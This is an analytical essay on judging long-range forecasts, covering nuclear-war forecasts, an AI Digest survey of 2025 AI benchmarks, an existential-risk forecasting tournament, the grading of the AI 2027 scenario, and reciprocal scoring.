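
### Near misses and a war that didn't happen

The specialists may have been lucky in how history turned out. To check, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some near misses had happened. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the weapons had then spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone would have scored much worse, and the lead would have shrunk to 0.36. If the failed attempts at independence in Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had succeeded, specialists and others would have scored equally well on forecasts about borders.

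The ranking survived all of these changes, but a nuclear war would have reversed it. In 1997 the forecasters also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no such war by 2022, so the specialists have the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, their score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell from one run of history which group judged the danger better, because even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years.

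The table also shows that a good record can leave a long-range question unsettled. The specialists did better over 25 years, but for the next century they expected almost the same risk as everyone else. Trusting them more therefore changes the forecast for 2097 by only about two percentage points.

One check on a long-range forecast needs no waiting at all, which is to compare it with the same person's short-range forecast. If the risk in each period is f and stays constant, the risk over T periods is

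1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so someone who sees a 10% chance in five years should see a 41% chance in 25. Forecasters who gave at least 10% for five years mostly gave less for the longer periods than this formula implies. They seem to have started from the first figure and adjusted it too little. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, although across all the forecasts expertise made no significant difference. The same check can be run on an AI forecaster, but a mismatch is not always a mistake, because the yearly chance of a breakthrough may rise as the technology improves.

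### The AI Digest survey

The closest thing to a test of rival long-range views on AI is a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Its 421 respondents forecast, around the start of 2025, what would happen in AI that year. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

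| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
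| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the levels changed during the survey because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model. The median forecast for FrontierMath was well below the eventual score before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards. The 40% forecast was therefore almost perfect partly because these errors cancelled out.

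The respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though few groups expected faster progress in AI. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

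Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, and about 77% of these contained the outcome. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears, because the roughly 900 intervals were for only seven outcomes. For revenue alone, 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, many of the intervals that missed would have contained it too.

Epoch AI then compared the people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

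The survey gives little evidence about whether one long-range view is better than the other, because it covered only five related benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI earlier did tend to expect higher benchmark scores, so the groups disagreed somewhat about 2025. But adding respondents wouldn't provide much more evidence about which group was right, because they would all be forecasting the same five results. The survey also included few people who thought human-level AI was several decades away, so it mainly compared those who expected it in the 2020s with those who expected it in the 2030s.

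Some of the disagreement is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, and two people can differ on that while forecasting the same scores. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and this is one of their main differences. Comparing the two groups' revenue forecasts would distinguish their views better than the comparison of their benchmark forecasts, because revenue depends on how useful AI is to the people who pay for it.

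### The existential-risk tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise to test directly whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about the distant future. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, on questions that ran from a few years to the end of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

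Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

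On AI, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters expected less than the experts did:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
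| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent, since they all reflect the same improvement in language models. Multiplying their ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the combined evidence is much closer in strength to a single result. Todd's 2026 comparison, which covered more recent progress, also favoured the experts.

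In green technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On these questions, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A track record that combines the two fields can hide the difference between the groups' accuracy on AI.

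The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not consistently see more or less danger than the least accurate quarter.

One likely reason is that the near-term questions didn't separate the rival views. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2070 and someone who finds the idea absurd can give the same probability for a test score in 2024. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Neither the worried nor the sceptical side persuaded the other much during four months of discussion, even with rewards for sharing their best arguments.

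More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree more sharply on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest choosing such questions on purpose. In what they call an adversarial collaboration, two opposing camps design a test together. Each camp states beforehand how likely it thinks each result is and how far each result would change its mind. In their example, sceptics give a 10% chance that expertise will show a sizeable benefit in forecasts of more than 25 years, and optimists give 50%. If the benefit appears, that result favours the optimists by 5 to 1, and the sceptics have already agreed that it should count.

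### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario describes events from 2025 onwards, so readers can check how closely the world is following it and adjust the later dates to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The overall pace was between 58% and 66%.

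That figure comes from averaging over categories of prediction. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, so counting predictions equally raises the figure.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the seven predictions about computing power all ran at 95% of the scenario's pace, and the other eight, two in each of four other categories, all ran at 57%. The same results average 75% over the 15 predictions but 65% over the five categories, because the second average gives computing power less weight.

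AI Futures Project prefers to average over categories because its main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and measures of ability bear on that more directly. This is a sensible reason, but the choice has a large effect on the dates. If the pace since April 2025 stays constant, the scenario's dates become:

| Pace | How the grade was worked out | Automation of programming | Superintelligence |
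|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | the scenario itself | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 84% | median of single predictions | May 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 75% | mean of single predictions | August 2027 | end of 2028 |
| 65% | roughly the average over categories | end of 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 58% | lowest average over categories | spring 2028 | start of 2030 |

The projected date for superintelligence is a year and a half later in the bottom row of the table than in the 84% row, although both dates come from the same 15 results. AI Futures Project also expected computing power to grow more slowly, so it moved its own projection from the date in the 65% row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

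The pace of a single indicator can be just as uncertain. The group calculated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of its 2025 model. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error, and growth was only 66% of the pace shown there. Progress on another indicator, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, looked far behind the forecast partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the early-2025 level.

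The scenario's worst miss on a benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score actually reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario did well on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. The scenario came closer than the AI Digest survey had, but it was published a few months later, when more was known.

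The group judged that most of its scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 had also held up. Some were easy, such as the description of how companies train their models, which was already accurate at publication. One clear miss was the top company's lead, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the group now put at no more than two.

In August 2026 the group's new estimate was that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But the group had since dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing a bad miss raises the average, and removing predictions that were mostly on schedule tends to lower it, so the rise since February is not a reliable measure of how much AI had sped up. The largest remaining error was about how much the public cares about AI. The group wondered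 whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI did seem to be getting more attention. That may be true, but forecasters can improve any grade by replacing indicators after they fail.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, based on the 1.7-fold speed-up they had derived from METR's findings about Anthropic. Within nine months, the scenario had therefore looked too fast by a third or more, then too fast by a tenth to a third, and then too slow.

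These verdicts can all be right, because the February and August grades were averages over many indicators and the November grade used only one. That indicator describes a single company and is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times, and most or all of the five-month lead would disappear.

Even so, the November result is better evidence on the long-range dispute than the earlier grades are. The scenario's most controversial claim is that AI will speed up its own development until progress becomes explosive. A sceptic could have agreed with nearly everything it predicted for 2025, including the revenue and the growth in computing power, and still have rejected that claim, so good grades on those predictions give the sceptic no reason to reconsider. A sceptic who thought AI unlikely to speed up research by a large amount does have reason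 to reconsider if it does so. Evaluators who want to know which long-range view is right should therefore give most weight to the indicators on which the rival views differ most.

These grades don't measure the accuracy of the authors' probabilities, because the scenario describes a single path. There was also no rival scenario to compare it with. If someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 had published an equally detailed account of 2025 and 2026, readers could compare the two on the same list.

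### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

Forecasts about 2050 or 2100 can't be scored soon enough to reward forecasters for careful work. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes tournaments that keep scoring short-range accuracy while trying out new methods for long-term debates. One such method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

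Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with good track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's penalty is

(f − m)²

where f is their forecast and m is the median forecast of the other team. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula, so the organisers can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in.

The hope is that honest work will still be the best strategy. Suppose three people must each estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the work, and expects careful people to reach the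 same answer, the other two have to do the work as well.

This argument explains why people might work hard, but it doesn't show that their forecasts would be accurate. If both teams rely on the same mistaken model, they will agree with each other and get full marks. Reciprocal scoring also penalises anyone who knows better than the other team. Suppose that in 2022 someone thought AI had a 30% chance of a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. If the other team were superforecasters, that person would have done best under reciprocal scoring by reporting about 2%. AI did achieve that result, so a forecast of 30% would have had a Brier score of 0.49, better than the 0.96 for a forecast of 2%.

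Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a partial remedy. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so someone who has found it can assume that the other team has too. This works for facts that anyone might come across, but it doesn't help someone whose advantage is better judgement about facts that everyone already has.

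Karger and colleagues tested how well the method motivates people. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win $100 for accuracy, some could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest could win it only in a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used people's whole distributions, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

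So reciprocal scoring can motivate forecasters to put in about as much effort as an ordinary score does. But the questions in this experiment ran for less than four weeks, a range at which superforecasters are known to be good. The superforecasters were also the most accurate group in the experiment, so matching their forecasts was a good way to be accurate. Nobody knows whether matching them would work as well for forecasts about AI in 2050.

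In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 in August 2020, along with the effects of 13 policies such as mask mandates. The teams ranked the policies in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They did much less well on the number of deaths:

| Year | Median forecast | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | about 379,000 |
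| 2021 | about 110,000 | about 317,000 by the end of September |

Anyone who had correctly expected more than 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have received one of the worst reciprocal scores. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

The agreement about policies is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government never adopted. Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking of policies with later research, with mixed results. A study of 114 European regions found that restricting large gatherings did relatively little, as the forecasters had expected. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy. The orders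 in the forecasting questions were stricter than most real ones, so this doesn't prove the forecasters wrong.

Reciprocal scoring of AI risk forecasts would measure how well people predict each other's views, but most readers want to know whose views about AI are right. In the existential-risk tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They would score worse for that under reciprocal scoring, even if they turn out to be right about AI.
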